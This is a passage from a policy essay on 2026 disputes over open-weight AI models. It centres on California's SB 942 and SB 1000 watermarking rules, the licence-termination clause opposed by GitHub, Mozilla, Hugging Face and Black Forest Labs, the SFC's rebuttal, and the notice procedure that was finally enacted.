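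The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't settle whether distillation helps an authoritarian government catch up. Masnick's argument about infrastructure is mostly against a ban, which Amodei also opposes. Their main disagreement is about the tests. Amodei says testing should determine whether open models carry extra risk, and he mentions research that might make open weights safer. Until such methods work well, though, Masnick's complaint about the tests will still apply.

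A company's staff may hold views that its signature doesn't reflect. Willison (2026) noted that on 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which supported the open-weights letter. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), the employees wanted the government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. A person can support both letters, because slowing the development of new models is different from restricting published ones. But many people at these companies share some of Anthropic's fears.

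### California's marking rule

Mozilla and the SFC took opposite sides in a dispute in California that summer. In 2024 the state had passed SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026. It requires large providers of AI systems to put a hidden, machine-readable marking in the images, video and audio those systems produce, but not in text. The marking contains the names of the provider and the system, the time, and a unique identifier.

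A customer with a copy of an image model might delete the step that adds the marking. To prevent this, the law's original clause, reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, required providers to make licensees agree by contract to keep the marking feature. If a provider knew that a licensee had disabled the feature, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

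Senator Josh Becker's SB 1000 revised the act. The text changed several times during 2026, according to the versions published by CalMatters:

| Version | What the provider had to do about a known forbidden change | What the licensee had to do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 942, 2024 | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Stop using the system |
| SB 1000, February and March 2026 | Revoke the licence within 48 hours | Stop using the system |
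| SB 1000, 9 June | Terminate an identifiable licensee's authorisation within 72 hours | Stop using and distributing the system, including modified copies |
| SB 1000, 21 August, as enacted | Within 72 hours, either terminate the authorisation or send the licensee a notice | After a notice, fix the system or stop using and distributing it, and report back within 96 hours |

SB 1000 also removed the threshold of a million monthly users, so the act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can access in California. This matters for the argument about licences because many small developers publish models under open licences.

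### The objection to ending licences

On 23 June, GitHub, the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, announced that it had joined Mozilla, Hugging Face and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. The four objected that requiring developers to end licences conflicts with open source licences, which are perpetual and irrevocable. People can build on somebody else's code because they know its author cannot later withdraw permission, and a developer who had to end licences could not offer that assurance.

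Suppose a design studio downloads an image model under the Apache licence, removes the marking step and uses the modified model in its own product. If the model's developer found out, the June text required her to terminate the studio's permission within 72 hours, but the Apache licence doesn't allow her to terminate it over a missing marking. She could comply only by choosing a different licence before she published the model.

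The coalition also argued that the clause was unnecessary, because the act already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems. It proposed adopting the approach of a European code of practice, which lets developers of open models meet this duty by describing good practice in the documentation.

These groups wanted to amend the bill rather than defeat it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) lists no opponents. The industry association TechNet offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. It too complained that model developers would have to police their systems' users.

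### The SFC's answer, clause by clause

Bradley Kuhn replied for the SFC on 3 July in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026). He thought the law was good on balance because it makes companies tell people more about their AI systems. He also went through the June text to show that free software licences could accommodate it.

The text required each licence to state that the system must keep complying with the act and that the provider could end the licence if it did not. Kuhn answered that permissive licences such as MIT let distributors add terms, so Microsoft could publish its Copilot assistant under the MIT licence with an extra term that satisfied California. He is right about this, but the coalition wanted developers to be able to use ordinary open licences without adding terms.

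Kuhn turned to copyleft to address the duty to terminate within 72 hours. The GPL is irrevocable only for people who comply with it and ends automatically for those who don't. He thought the June text suited the GPL better than the existing law did, because it replaced "revoke" with "terminate", the word the GPL uses. However, a studio that removes a marking does not violate the GPL, which exists partly to let people make such changes.

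Kuhn's remaining argument relied on section 12 of GPLv3, under which anyone who cannot satisfy both the licence and another legal duty must stop distributing the program. He read this to mean that everyone from the original company to its licensees would have to stop distributing the system. His reading omits the bill's requirement that licensees also stop using the system. GPLv3 puts no conditions on running a program privately, so a studio that kept using its altered copy without sharing it would comply with the licence but breach the statute. Kuhn acknowledged that a court might find a conflict and suggested that a simple addition to GPLv3 could resolve it.

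He also called the dispute moot, because no widely used AI system is close to being free software, and he complained that GitHub had not named one model whose release the existing law had prevented. That complaint proves little, because the existing law covered only the largest providers and had not yet taken effect. Black Forest Labs has released some image models under the Apache licence, and the question of whether it may withdraw that licence arises even if it never publishes its training data.

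The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) asked supporters to write to Senator Becker. Its template letter, *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, accuses the companies of "purposely misunderstanding open source licensing" and tells Becker that the bill seems to have "no fatal flaws" in that respect. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) wanted the licence term to require more, proposing that a system making minor edits to marked content should update the marking and keep a link to the original.

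### What became law

On 21 August the legislature rewrote the clause. Developers no longer have to put special terms in their licences, but they must tell licensees about their duties under the act. If a developer learns of a forbidden change, she can send a notice instead of ending the licence. According to the Assembly's analysis, published by CalMatters, the new procedure accounts for "common digital licensing practices", which is close to what the coalition had asked for. The Assembly passed the bill by 72 votes to none, and it took effect immediately when the governor signed it on 30 September.

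The developer in the example can now keep the Apache licence and send the studio a notice. The studio must then restore the marking or stop using the model, and tell her which it has done. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), if the studio doesn't report back, or admits it has done neither, she must report it to the state's attorney general. The act makes any "violator" liable for $5,000 per violation, and that term seems to include a studio that ignores the notice.

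The coalition therefore got most of what it wanted for licences, but owners still may not remove the marking. The restriction now comes from a statute instead of a private licence, which fits the FSF's view that elected governments, not developers, should decide what people may not do. It fits less well with owner control, since the studio may not run its altered model even on its own computer. Neither the FSF nor EFF appears to have taken a position on the bill.

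Another part of the act may affect open models more. From January 2027, websites that let people download models must not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required marking. The Build, a technical blog, pointed out in August that removing the user threshold would extend this rule from the models of perhaps a dozen companies to everybody's image, video and audio models. It predicted that cautious websites would block uploads or exclude users in California instead of checking each model.

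The Build also pointed out a problem that the August amendments did not solve. The marking must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but anyone who has the weights and code can delete the step that adds it. The act applies only as far as compliance is "technically feasible". The text does not settle whether that phrase excuses developers of open-weight models from making the marking hard to remove, or whether they cannot lawfully publish such models in California.

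### Why the sides changed

Commercial interest explains most of what the companies did. Nvidia sells chips that can run any developer's model, and startups save money by building on free models. Google signed a letter praising models that anyone can modify about two months before its Android rules took effect. Kuhn recalls that Microsoft campaigned against copyleft for 20 years before its subsidiary defended irrevocable licences. These positions are hard to reconcile as principles, but a company can profit from openness in what it uses and control over what it sells. Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models and publishes no weights, also has a commercial interest. None of this shows whether Amodei is right about viruses or Nvidia about competition.

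Funding is a weaker explanation for the non-profits. Mozilla has long received most of its revenue from Google, but it was among the first 25 signatories, and Google joined later. The Linux Foundation depends on corporate members, many of which also signed, so refusing would have been awkward. But it had supported openness in AI for years, so this is not evidence that money changed its position.

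The SFC plainly distrusted AI companies. Kuhn accused the coalition of "disinformation" and did not believe that Microsoft cared about users' licences. This distrust may explain why an organisation devoted to copyleft put so much effort into defending a clause that ended licences. EFF was more worried about the government when it joined FIRE and the Cato Institute in defending an AI company against the Pentagon, so distrust of AI companies can't explain its choices as easily.

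The difference between software freedom and openness better explains the split among the non-profits. The SFC sees little freedom to protect in today's popular models, whether or not their weights are public. Mozilla and the OSI defend partly open models, so they have more to lose when a law restricts those models. Torvalds and the FSF divided in a similar way over GPLv3. This explanation is an inference, since the FSF and the SFC have not said why they didn't sign the July letter.

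Lessig is an exception. He supported SB 1047 despite his long ties to Creative Commons, the FSF and EFF. Someone from either tradition can conclude that future models will be too dangerous to release openly.
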